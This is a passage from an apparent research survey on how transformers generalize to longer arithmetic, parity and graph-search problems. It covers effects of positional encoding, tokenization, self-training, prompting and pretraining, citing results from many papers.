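The odd-looking figures arise because the network ignores some digits. Dropping the fifth digits removes a multiple of 10,000 from the sum. Since 10,000 leaves a remainder of 100 when divided by 150, the answer is off by 0, 50 or 100, and is right by luck about a third of the time. When the divisor is 101, the remainder is 1. The fifth digits add up to at most 18, so dropping them shifts the answer by 1 to 18 and the answer is never right. With six or more digits, the shift is occasionally a multiple of 101, which makes the answer right.

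So a theory of small networks can predict accuracy at a given problem size, at least when it correctly identifies the function the network has learned. The same table also shows the risk of judging tasks by their appearance, since the tasks with 100 and 101 are almost the same for a person with a calculator but produce opposite results in the network.

### More numbers as well as longer ones

In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add between 2 and 10 numbers of up to 10 digits each, then tested them on sums with both more numbers and longer ones, up to 30 numbers of 30 digits.

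Networks that gave only the final answer got almost nothing right beyond the training range. To write one digit of the answer, such a network needs the matching digit from every number in the sum, so it must attend to more places at once when the sum has more numbers. Cho and colleagues instead trained networks to write running totals. For 57 + 48 + 96, the network writes 000, 750, 501 and 102, which are 0, 57, 105 and 201 with their digits reversed. To write each new total, the network needs only the previous total and the next number.

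They combined this with a positional encoding that labels each digit with its place value and each number with its place in the list. With both changes, two-layer networks reached a median accuracy of at least 90% on every combination of number count and length tested. The largest problems require 1,023 correct tokens in a row, so solving 90% of them means getting about 99.99% of the tokens right. A bigger network was again no better. The six-layer version, with about 63 million parameters, fell as low as 67.8% on some combinations.

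Running totals alone were not enough, because networks that used them with two more general encodings failed to add thirteen 13-digit numbers. A similar method for multiplication splits the problem into one-digit multiplications and a sum. It extended from 10-digit numbers to products of a 20-digit and a 15-digit number, with a median accuracy of roughly 79% or more. In both cases the researchers already knew the procedure and built it into the written steps and the position labels. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that this works only for tasks with a well-defined structure.

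### Searching a graph

Many reasoning problems involve finding a path through a set of connections, such as a chain of "if A, then B" statements from an assumption to a conclusion. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a list of one-way connections between points, a start and a goal. The transformers had to name the next point on a path to the goal.

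They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps a model must search before it can tell the right path from the wrong ones. Suppose one path from A goes through B and C to the goal, and another goes through D and E to F. The lookahead is 3, because the wrong path is as long as the right one.

How well the networks learned to search depended heavily on the training graphs. Long lookaheads are extremely rare in simple random graphs, and a six-layer network trained on 883 million such graphs did poorly even at a lookahead of 5. Saparov and colleagues then generated graphs with all lookaheads up to 20 in equal proportion, and removed patterns that would let a network guess the answer without searching. A network of the same size trained on these graphs learned to search almost perfectly. The easier graphs may have helped it learn the harder ones, whereas the ring problem of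 Abbe and colleagues doesn't provide easier examples to learn from first.

When the training graphs had lookaheads of at most 12, however, the network could solve graphs with lookaheads of 13 and 14 but no higher. Saparov and colleagues examined its internal computations and found that, for each point in the graph, the network stores a set of points reachable from it. If 3 is in the set for point 1, and 5 is in the set for point 3, the next layer can add 5 to the set for point 1. The network could double its search distance with every layer by merging the largest sets available. But it had more layers than it needed for a lookahead of 12 and often merged smaller sets, so the procedure it learned stopped working soon after the training range.

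With the network's size fixed, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks did not solve this. On graphs of up to 31 points, they made faster progress early in training, but their size had no clear relation to how long they took to find the full solution. Having the network write out its search in steps made the task easier to learn, but larger graphs remained difficult. In this setting, larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation overall.

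Saparov and colleagues take this as evidence that scale alone will not enable transformers to search robustly, though they acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently. Their experiments support the claim only for small networks.

### Training on the model's own answers

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that can solve problems slightly longer than its training examples could progress to much longer ones by training on its own answers. They first trained a 14-million-parameter transformer on 2 million correct sums of up to 16 digits, with the digits written in reverse order. The network then answered 50,000 17-digit problems, trained on its uncorrected answers along with the earlier data, and repeated the process with 18-digit problems. After further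 rounds, it could add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. The same method extended string copying from 10 symbols to over 120.

On harder tasks the method collapsed because mistakes in one round became training data for the next, which Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. With ordinary digit order, accuracy broke down within ten rounds. Wrong answers tended to be too short, so they discarded answers much shorter than the longest in their batch. With this filter, a network that started with sums of up to 10 digits stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits.

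For multiplication, they trained five networks from different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, the networks averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. The variation between seeds, which was a problem in the addition experiments, is useful here because networks with different faults seldom agree on the same wrong answer. With both voting and the length filter, the networks progressed from five-digit to nine-digit multiplication with almost perfect accuracy. On mazes, voting among three networks let them progress from paths of 9 steps to paths of 30, and worked about as well as a program that checked the paths.

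This is close to what someone who can label only easy problems would want, but it depends on what kind of errors the networks make. Voting cannot remove a mistake that all the networks share. When Lee and colleagues deliberately added errors, realistic ones such as missing or slightly wrong digits did more damage than random answers. The networks also tended to memorize their own mistakes, but they could often still generalize if the mistakes were few enough.

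The method also requires a reliable way to make problems slightly harder and a model that can already solve some of the harder ones. Multiplication without intermediate steps fails the second condition. In arithmetic, adding a digit is an obvious way to increase difficulty, but Lee and colleagues note that mathematics and natural language have no agreed equivalent.

They also ran the method on two pretrained Llama models, with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using reversed addition. The 3-billion model extrapolated better than the 1-billion model, and both reached longer sums in fewer rounds than the small network. Pretraining might explain the difference from the small network, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of size or positional encoding, which the Llama models kept and the small network lacked. The faster schedule in this comparison also used test accuracy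 to choose the next lengths, which requires correct answers to the hard problems.

### Failures to express, learn and generalize

When a network gets a long problem wrong, it may be unable to express a correct solution, it may be unable to learn one, or it may have learned a solution that works only on short problems. Researchers can often tell these explanations apart by training networks from scratch, because they control the training data.

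Cho and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with four attention heads can express their method for adding many numbers. In their experiments, networks of this kind succeeded, while one-layer networks with two heads failed on longer numbers. Two heads may be too few to express the solution, but the experiment alone doesn't prove this.

Saparov and colleagues' networks failed to learn the task on large graphs. In theory, a number of layers that grows logarithmically with the graph's size is enough, according to work cited in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025). The networks failed even on the graphs they were training on, with an effectively unlimited supply of examples, so neither a lack of data nor a shift to harder test problems can explain the result. The addition networks that were perfect at 40 digits and poor at 100, by contrast, failed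 to generalize. More examples of the same lengths might not help them, since they already fit those lengths perfectly.

The experimental control that makes these diagnoses possible also limits how well they apply to language models. Shintani's network had to learn what a digit's position means from one format, so an extra zero was enough to make it fail. A pretrained model has seen numbers in many formats, so it is unlikely to share this fault. Sensitivity to random seeds may also change, because researchers who fine-tune the same pretrained model all start from the same weights. This removes one source of variation but leaves the order of the data. If those weights favor a solution that fails on long problems, every run could fail in the same way, and a vote among the runs would not reveal the failure.

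## Arithmetic and parity in pretrained models

Large language models fine-tuned on short parity or arithmetic problems usually fail on longer ones, as networks trained from scratch do. The same kind of model can solve much longer problems when its prompt includes a few worked examples.

### Parity by fine-tuning and by prompting

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four versions of LaMDA, a Google language model, to answer parity questions directly. The models had between 244 million and 64 billion parameters and were trained on strings of 10 to 21 bits. In tests on strings of up to 40 bits, all four did poorly on those longer than 21 bits, and model size made little difference.

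In another experiment, Anil and colleagues kept every string at 30 bits and varied the number of 1s, which was between 10 and 20 in the training strings. Accuracy was 100% within that range and no better than chance outside it. The model had apparently learned to count the 1s and associate each count with an answer, so it had not learned an answer for a count of 21. A C-RASP program that checks whether the count is 1, 3 or 5 has the same weakness.

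Hahn and Rofin's theorem gives reason to expect failure on long enough strings, but it does not explain why the failures begin so soon after 21 bits.

LaMDA models fine-tuned to solve parity with a scratchpad still failed on longer strings, even though each step is simple. For the string 01101, the scratchpad records the running answer after each bit, 0 1 0 0 1, and each entry depends only on the previous entry and the current bit. On longer strings, the models made mistakes even in the early steps, which they got right when the string was short. This is probably because they had not learned to pick out the relevant bit when there were more bits around it. Padding the inputs so that this bit was always equally far away helped but did not solve the problem.

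Prompting worked much better. Anil and colleagues gave a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA a few short worked examples in English, in which a coin starts heads up and each person in a list either flips it or doesn't. Without fine-tuning, the model wrote out the coin's state after each person and remained fairly accurate on lists of 20 people. The written steps were essential, since prompts with only questions and answers did poorly even on short problems.

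The difference probably arises because fine-tuning rewards any solution that works at the training lengths, even one that fails at all other lengths, while a prompted model has to use abilities from pretraining, where it learned to continue patterns of many different lengths. Once it follows the pattern in the examples, it only has to decide on each line whether one flip turns the coin over.

A comparison on the coin-flip task supports this explanation. Fine-tuning on written solutions improved overall accuracy but made the model less accurate than the original on the longest lists. When worked examples preceded the fine-tuning problems, accuracy improved on long lists too.

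However, the difference between the fine-tuning and prompting results can't be attributed to prompting alone, because model size and problem format also differed. The prompted model was twice the size of the largest one fine-tuned on bit strings. The coin problems also had a more helpful format, with a number labeling each flip, while the bit strings had no such labels. Each number appeared again beside the matching step, so the model could find the next flip by searching for its number, much as small addition networks use index hints.

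Fine-tuning with worked examples in the prompt also did not work on every task. Anil and colleagues tried it on short computer programs, where the model had to track the values of variables, and on an artificial format that the unmodified model handled badly. The fine-tuned model failed on long problems in both tasks. Worked examples seem to help mainly when the model has already learned a method in pretraining that works at any length.

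### How the digits are written

The format of the numbers matters for pretrained models as well. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) fine-tuned T5, an earlier Google model, on just 1,000 sums at a time and tested it on sums of the same lengths. With numbers written normally, as in 832, a version with 220 million parameters got no sums right when the numbers had five or more digits. Putting spaces between the digits helped, but accuracy fell to zero by 15 digits. Labelling each digit with its place value, as in "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0", gave almost 100% accuracy up to 15 digits.

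These differences largely disappeared with more data. After 10 million examples, nearly every format gave over 99.9% accuracy on numbers of up to 30 digits.

Results were different for longer numbers. Nogueira and colleagues trained T5 models of four sizes on numbers of up to 50 digits and tested them on 60-digit addition. They wrote the answers either in the usual order or with the last digit first.

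| Parameters | Accuracy, usual order | Accuracy, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.4% | 0% |
| 220 million | 86.2% | 0% |
| 770 million | 44.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 billion | 98.8% | 97.4% |

The largest model did best, but it had trained on numbers nearly as long as those in the test. None of the three larger models got any 20-digit sums right when trained on numbers of up to 15 digits.

Reversing the digits, which greatly helps small networks, made extrapolation worse here. Nogueira and colleagues suspected that a model writing in reverse tends to stop at the longest length it saw in training, whereas in the usual order its first token determines the length. But the errors they examined had a different cause. One model trained on 30-digit numbers wrote the first 23 labels of a long answer correctly, skipped from 10e38 to 10e27, then continued in order to the end.

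Results also varied between training runs in pretrained models, as they did in small networks. Changing the random seed that generated the training data shifted accuracy on longer numbers by 20 to 40 percentage points, even though every run started from the same pretrained weights.

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* offers a possible reason why a format that helps one model can hurt another. Its small networks learned four-digit addition fastest when the format matched that of the three-digit sums they had already learned. Networks that had learned to write detailed steps had difficulty switching to any other format. Most numbers in a language model's training data are in their usual order, so reversing the digits of an answer may hurt the model more than it helps. The paper also fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and found that reversing the digits hurt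 subtraction.

Most of the models that the paper calls pretrained, however, had trained only on shorter sums, not text. To learn one more digit, those networks needed between 1,000 and 5,000 new examples if the sums were reversed or came with written steps. In the usual format, the number of examples needed grew with each added digit. A network fine-tuned only on four-digit sums in the usual format also forgot how to add shorter numbers, while one that wrote detailed steps kept that ability. These experiments show how a network builds on easier arithmetic, but they don't test the effect of pretraining on text.

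### Multiplication with written steps

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, up to a four-digit number times a two-digit one. The model was almost perfect within that range, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger problems. They also kept training for 60 passes through the data, in case a general method emerged late, but it made no difference.

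They then trained GPT-3 to write out long multiplication step by step, on problems up to three digits by two. It again did almost perfectly within the training range and failed on larger problems. Its answers did not always depend on the steps. On four-digit by two-digit problems, 82.3% of the correct answers came after at least one mistake in the working. Similarly, with enough examples, the small networks in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* learned addition even when the steps in their training data were random.

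Dziri and colleagues argue that the models match pieces of a calculation to pieces they saw in training. The calculations needed for a test problem had appeared more often in the training data when a model got the problem right than when it got it wrong. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since common calculations may also be easier.

They also argue mathematically that models must eventually fail as calculations get longer, because independent errors at each step compound, as they do over the digits of a long sum. Their proofs assume that a model rarely reaches the right answer by luck after a mistake. The argument rules out perfect reliability at unlimited length, but how long a calculation a model can complete depends on how often it makes an error at each step. The small networks of Cho and colleagues made few enough errors to write over a thousand correct tokens in a row.

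### Giving the model the rule

The next two methods state the rule, so the model doesn't have to infer it from solved problems. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022) used algorithmic prompting, in which the worked examples spell out each operation in enough detail to leave little room for misreading. With this prompt, a language model added numbers almost perfectly at lengths of up to 19 digits. Longer problems began to exceed the amount of text it could read at once. With ordinary examples or a looser chain of thought, its accuracy declined as the answers got longer.

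*Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) applied the idea to fine-tuning. The researchers put the rules of addition into the input and trained the model to recite the relevant rule before carrying out each step. Models trained on sums of one to five digits could add numbers of up to 12 digits, with as few as 100 training examples.

This makes it hard to attribute the failures on parity and multiplication to fine-tuning itself. The scratchpads in those experiments recorded the result of each step, but the model had to work out how to find the inputs for the next. When the model is given the rule, it can look up what to do and has less to learn from the short examples. A hundred sums are also too few to teach addition from scratch, so the fine-tuning probably drew on skills the model already had.

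The drawback is that someone has to be able to write down the rule. That is easy for addition, but a person who can write down a full procedure for a hard problem can usually also check the answer, and so has less need for easy-to-hard generalization.

### Tokens that contain several digits

Small networks trained from scratch on arithmetic usually receive one token per digit. Many language models instead receive several digits in one token, which can cause errors unrelated to the length of the calculation.

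*IGC* (2025) describes how Meta's Llama 3.1 groups the digits of a number in threes from left to right, so that 6543210 becomes 654, 321 and 0. The 4 stands for tens of thousands here but for thousands in 654321, so the model needs the length of the whole number to determine any digit's place value.

The groups can also fail to line up with those in the answer. For example, 6543210 + 5432109 = 11975319, which becomes

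654 | 321 | 0 + 543 | 210 | 9 = 119 | 753 | 19.

No group in the answer is the sum of the groups above it. Grouping from the right gives

6 | 543 | 210 + 5 | 432 | 109 = 11 | 975 | 319,

and now the model can add each pair of groups separately.

*Tokenization counts* (2024) tested the effect of digit grouping on a commercial chat model by putting commas in the numbers, which forces the grouping to start from the right. With eight solved examples in the prompt, accuracy on addition rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. The model could evidently add these numbers, so the lower figure alone would have understated its ability.

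Newer models show the same effect. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick et al., 2026) found that GPT-5 added numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three, so it did better on some longer sums than on shorter ones. GPT-5 also groups digits in threes from the left, and all the groups are full only at those lengths. Theories of length generalization would not predict this pattern, because they describe the task and the network but not how the digits are grouped into tokens.

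Tokenization doesn't explain every arithmetic failure. In tests by Bie and colleagues, models that appear to read one digit per token misaligned digits more often overall than models with longer tokens. Dziri and colleagues trained a large transformer from scratch on 90 million multiplications of up to four digits by four, with one token per digit. It could not solve new three-digit by three-digit problems, which were well within its training range.

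### Long arithmetic in current models

Language models released in 2025, years after LaMDA, T5 and GPT-3, still make mistakes on long sums when they have no calculator. Bie and colleagues asked several of them to add two random numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Without a tool, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already made some mistakes at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, although it occasionally failed to use the tool or copied the result wrongly.

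Two kinds of mistake account for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted by a few places. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made mostly misalignment errors. Small networks trained without index hints make a similar mistake.

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were what Bie and colleagues call close carries, in which the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry a 1 from a column that adds up to 10. For 11 + 19, it might start its answer with a 2 instead of a 3. This error is understandable because the model writes the tens digit before the ones digit.

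These slips seem to be largely independent of each other. They can occur in about a fifth of the columns in a random sum, or about 20 columns in a 100-digit sum. A model that gets each of these columns wrong 1% of the time would get them all right in about 82% of 100-digit sums (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82) and about 96% of 20-digit sums. Accuracy then falls gradually with length, unlike in fine-tuned T5, where it could drop to zero just past the training range.

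Multiplication is much harder than addition for a model that answers with little or no written reasoning. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) measured how often models got the first 15 significant digits of an answer right at their lowest and highest reasoning settings.

| Model | Addition, least reasoning | Addition, most reasoning | Multiplication, least reasoning | Multiplication, most reasoning |
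|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |

With little reasoning, all four models do similarly poorly at multiplication, as one would expect from the results with small networks. With the most reasoning, GPT-5 multiplies almost as well as it adds, but the other three still do much worse at multiplication than addition. Reasoning models do not always do better than other models, however. *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on ten multiplications of two five-digit numbers, three times each. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got all 30 right. DeepSeek-V3 got 28, but DeepSeek-R1, the same company's reasoning model, got only four. The sample is small, and the researchers note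 that R1 did much better in other evaluations.

Small open models struggle to multiply even short numbers. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five of them on nearly 17,000 multiplications and allowed them only a few tokens for the answer. Qwen3.5-2B, with about 2 billion parameters, got 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit problems right. Its wrong answers were still close, with an average error of 1.1% across the whole test. In the tens column, 92.7% of its wrong digits had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit, compared with about 44% for random errors. The model therefore kept some exact information about digits it got wrong, which a score that counts only perfect answers does not measure.

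Larger models seem to rely less on memory. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on multiplication. Small models did clearly better on problems that appeared in a large body of text than on problems that didn't, which suggests that they had memorized answers. Larger models more often got the last digit right and missed by an exact multiple of 10, as a person doing long multiplication might. But carries reduced accuracy more in the larger models.

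Arithmetic in an unfamiliar base is harder to do from memory, because text contains few examples of it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gave reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, up to 32 attempts at each problem. They solved every addition problem in base 10 and did worst on multiplication in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 failed to solve 6% of three-digit multiplications in base 7 and 74% of four-digit ones.

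## The same task from random and from pretrained weights

The language models in the arithmetic experiments differed from the small networks in size, tokenization and problem format as well as in pretraining. Training one architecture on the same examples, once starting from random weights and once from pretrained weights, removes the other differences.

Starting from pretrained weights might help for three reasons. Pretraining may have built circuits that the model can reuse for the new task, such as attention heads that find earlier copies of a token. It may have produced better input representations, so that the vector for "8" already encodes that 8 is even. Or it may just make optimization easier, because training progresses faster from weights of a suitable magnitude, whatever the model learned before.

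These explanations have different implications for long problems. A circuit that finds matching tokens could work over distances that never came up in fine-tuning, so reusing it might help a model extrapolate. If pretraining only makes optimization easier, the model might just find the same solution sooner and still fail on longer problems. Most experiments with this design can't show which explanation is right, because they test only on new problems of the same size as the training problems. The first two experiments below also test longer problems.

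### Following a chain of assignments

*Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, 2022) used BERT, a 12-layer Google model pretrained to fill in missing words. The task gives the model a list of variables, each defined as 1, −1, another variable, or the negative of another variable. Given "c = +b; a = +1; b = −a", the model has to work out that a is 1, b is −1 and c is −1. The clauses come in random order, so the model also has to find which clause to use next.

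Every input had 12 variables. In training, the model received the correct answers only for the first six in the chain, but it was tested on all 12. Because training and test inputs were equally long, only the number of reasoning steps was new, and unfamiliar positions could not cause a failure on the later variables.

BERT learned the first six variables whether it started from random or pretrained weights. The randomly initialized model did slightly better than chance on the seventh and failed on the rest. The pretrained model learned variables much further along the chain and needed far fewer passes through the data. Accuracy varied a good deal between runs, but the pretrained model always did better.

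Replacing "=" and "−" with arbitrary tokens made no difference, so knowing what those symbols mean was not the reason. Zhang and colleagues then examined the pretrained model's attention on these inputs before any fine-tuning. Some heads attended from each token to other copies of the same token, which would connect the "a" in "b = −a" to the "a" in "a = +1". Others attended to neighboring tokens, which would carry the value of a across the clause to b. Following the chain means alternating between these two steps.

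To test whether these patterns were enough, the researchers took BERT with random weights and trained two heads in each layer to imitate them on sequences of random tokens. At that point, the model had processed no text and no LEGO problems. After ordinary training on the task, it generalized much better than BERT trained on the task directly from random weights, and it recovered much of the benefit of pretraining. In a harder version of the task, where each clause applies one of six operations instead of one of two, the imitation-trained model matched pretrained BERT and sometimes beat it, but no model did well on more than one extra variable.

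Pretraining also kept BERT from learning a shortcut. When training covered all 12 variables, BERT trained from random weights learned the last one before most of the others. The last variable is easy to spot because it appears only once, and its value depends only on whether the total number of minus signs is odd or even, so the model can predict its value without following the chain.

The shortcut hurt extrapolation. Models trained on the first five variables and the last one did worse on the variables in between than models trained on only the first five, even though the first group had more information. The pretrained and imitation models did not learn the last variable early. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models learned the whole chain before the shortcut could develop.

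Pretraining was neither necessary nor sufficient for extrapolation. Pretrained BERT, trained on answers for only the first two of eight variables, did not extrapolate to later ones. ALBERT, a version of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer, was randomly initialized and solved two variables beyond those it was trained on almost perfectly, probably because repeating a layer suits a task that repeats a step. Each variable's value is the parity of the minus signs before it in the chain, so Hahn and Rofin's theorem gives reason to expect any of these models to fail on long enough chains.

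### Borrowing length from a related task

*Extrapolation by Association* tested whether a model can learn to solve long problems in one task from long examples of another. It trained six-layer transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse, together with two simpler tasks of up to 32 digits. One was to add each column and ignore the carries, and the other was to mark the columns that receive a carry. For 852 + 643, which is 258 + 346 reversed, the answers to the simpler tasks are 4950 and 0110. Adding these two answers column by column, again without carrying, gives 4060, which is the full sum, 0604, reversed.

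Networks trained only on the sums failed soon after 16 digits. With the two companion tasks, the best runs could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, which was as far as the companion tasks went. Accuracy stayed low beyond that length. The same happened with string tasks and mazes. In the mazes, training on longer shortest-path problems helped networks trace a depth-first search, which explores a branch and then backtracks, and training on longer search traces helped them find shortest paths.

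Seeing longer inputs was not enough. When the 32-digit task was to copy the first number, the networks still could not add numbers of more than 16 digits. Training on longer string reversals did not help with string copying either. The benefit was also unreliable. Five networks trained on the same data from different random weights gave very different results on long sums, and their accuracy on these sums rose and fell sharply during training. Transfer worked best when the two tasks' training lengths were within a factor of two of each other.

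The researchers repeated some of these experiments with SmolLM-360M, a 32-layer language model pretrained on text and code. Training on related longer tasks again helped it add longer numbers, and training on the copying control again did not. SmolLM also extrapolated well to longer strings when copying, which the small networks trained only on string copying had failed to do. This result differs from what theory predicts for models trained only on copying, but SmolLM may have seen many long copies during pretraining.

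Then they removed the companion tasks and fine-tuned SmolLM only on short sums or only on small mazes. They started from checkpoints between steps 160,000 and 2.56 million of pretraining. The later the checkpoint, the better the fine-tuned model did on longer sums and larger mazes.

Before fine-tuning, SmolLM got almost no reversed sums right when prompted, so it had not already learned the task. For the mazes, the researchers added new tokens for the points, so the model could not have learned anything about those tokens from text. Pretraining seems to have played the same role as a companion task.

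All the checkpoints have the same architecture, which rules out model size as the explanation. But the earliest already had 160,000 steps of pretraining, so the experiment compares less pretraining with more and doesn't include random weights. The paper's from-scratch networks are a poor substitute, since they have six layers and SmolLM has 32.

The paper also gives some evidence that related tasks share attention heads. To measure how much each task relied on each head, the researchers replaced the head's output with its average and recorded how much accuracy fell. During training, the more closely a network's accuracy on the main task matched its accuracy on the companion task across lengths, the more the two tasks tended to rely on the same heads. This held for arithmetic and for strings, but not for the unrelated control. A direct comparison of attention patterns showed the same relationship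 only for arithmetic.

This is a correlation, and it comes only from the small networks. It doesn't show that sharing heads caused the transfer, or that SmolLM reused heads from its pretraining in the same way.

### What number vectors contribute

For short sums, much of the benefit of pretraining can come from the vectors that represent the numbers. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". No number in a question was larger than 260, and each number was a single token. The model got 99.74% of new questions right when training started from pretrained weights, and 94.44% when it started from random weights.

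The pretrained model combines a rough estimate with information about remainders. For 15 + 93, some layers favor numbers close to 108, others favor even numbers or numbers that end in 8, and together these single out 108. The model trained from scratch makes only the rough estimate, and its answers are often off by one.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues confirmed these roles by filtering out parts of the signal inside the pretrained model. The estimate comes mainly from the MLPs, the small networks that process each position separately. Removing the slowly varying signals from the MLPs cut accuracy to 36%, and the model's wrong answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Removing the rapidly repeating signals from attention cut accuracy to 78%, with errors smaller than 6.

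In pretrained models, the vectors for numbers already contain information about remainders. They have components, called Fourier features, that repeat every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers. A component that repeats every two numbers separates odd from even, and one that repeats every ten helps identify the last digit. The vectors of the model trained from scratch had no such components.

A smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, got only 53.95% of the sums right when trained from random weights. Zhou, Fu and colleagues then gave it pretrained token vectors, kept those fixed, and trained every other weight from random values. Accuracy rose to 100% with each of five random seeds. The network had no pretrained attention heads or MLPs, so the pretrained token vectors were enough to produce the improvement.

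Larger models appear to use the same features without fine-tuning. With four examples in the prompt, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) was off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of the sums it got wrong, and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) in 73%. Both models also had the repeating components in their internal signals.

The vectors may not help with longer numbers. Each number in this task fit into a single token, so the model never had to align digits. A model can encode that 15 is odd and ends in 5 and still fail to align the digits of two 50-digit numbers.

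### Pretraining on the task's own data

Pretraining can help a lot even when it adds no new data. *Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) studied the Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with inputs of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. The tasks include evaluating nested lists of operations and tracing lines in images. Researchers had usually trained models on these tasks from random weights, and transformers did much worse than state space models, a newer design that passes a running summary along the sequence.

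Amos and colleagues first trained each model to predict hidden tokens in the task's own training inputs, before training it to give the answers. With this extra stage, a transformer's average accuracy rose from 74.3% to 86.2%. A leading state space model, S4, started at 86.1% and improved by less than one point, so the 12-point gap between the architectures almost disappeared.

Longer training does not explain the benefit, which remained when the models trained from scratch got the same total computation. Transformers appeared weak in large part because they are difficult to train from random weights with only the final answers as feedback. This difficulty could also explain some failures in small-network experiments, which also start from random weights and often give feedback only on answers.

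Learning to predict the inputs could still have built useful circuits, so the result doesn't prove that easier optimization is the whole explanation. But pretraining also raised a small transformer's accuracy on the nested lists from 36% to 60%, even though the numbers in them are random and a model can rarely work out a hidden one from the rest. This suggests that a model doesn't need to learn much about the content to benefit from pretraining.

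Pretraining on ordinary text gave less consistent results. Amos and colleagues compared Pythia 70M, a small language model, with a copy with random weights. They replaced the model's usual tokens with single characters or pixels, so both versions had to learn new input vectors.

| Task | Random weights | Pretrained on text |
|---|---|---|
| Nested lists of operations | 41.2% | 43.1% |
| Sentiment of movie reviews | 69.3% | 83.4% |
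| Matching related documents | 76.5% | 84.3% |
| Classifying images | 52.6% | 67.4% |
| Tracing lines in images | 74.3% | 80.1% |

Text pretraining helped Pythia slightly more with classifying images, given as a long row of pixels, than with movie reviews. It made little difference on the nested-list task, which most resembles the synthetic tasks in length generalization research. Neither the pretrained nor the randomly initialized model did better than chance on a longer version of the line-tracing task.

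The Long Range Arena results measure accuracy on new examples from the same tasks the models trained on. The training inputs were similarly long, so the improvements don't show that pretraining helps with inputs longer than those in training.

### Moving and scrambling pretrained weights

A more direct way to separate the explanations is to transfer only part of a pretrained network, or to damage its weights before training continues. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did both in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*. They pretrained small transformers on data generated by simple rules, such as balanced brackets, copied sequences or sequences with the repeats removed. Then they fine-tuned them on tasks such as addition, sorting and looking up a value in a list by its key.

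After pretraining on copying, a network that kept all its weights reached 18.8% accuracy on the retrieval task, while one that kept only the attention weights and started with random weights elsewhere reached 99.0%. The pretrained attention weights were useful for retrieval, and the other pretrained weights lowered accuracy. For reversed addition, more of the benefit of pretraining came from the MLPs.

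Shinnick and colleagues also combined attention layers from a network pretrained to remove repeats with MLPs from one pretrained on a cellular automaton, a simple rule that updates a row of 0s and 1s. The combined network scored between 80% and 99% on retrieval, sorting and two forms of addition, while each original network did badly on at least one of these tasks.

They also shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Retrieval and addition lost much of the benefit of pretraining, so that benefit didn't come only from the sizes of the weights. Sorting and language modeling kept more of it, so for some tasks part of the gain comes from a better scale for the weights.

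In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that pretraining on balanced brackets raised retrieval accuracy from 10% to 98%, and they tested some other simple explanations for the gain. Pretrained networks tend to have sharper attention, with most of the weight on a few positions, but training a network to have sharper attention did not produce the same benefits. Shuffling the sequences in the pretraining data reduced accuracy to that of a random start. The gain depended on the structure of the data and the particular attention patterns that the network learned from it.

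The best pretraining data depended on the task. Pretraining on brackets helped with retrieval, while pretraining on a cellular automaton helped with reversed addition. A general improvement in trainability would probably have helped more evenly across tasks. For multiplication, some rule-generated data gave Shinnick and colleagues' networks a better start than a large collection of web text did.

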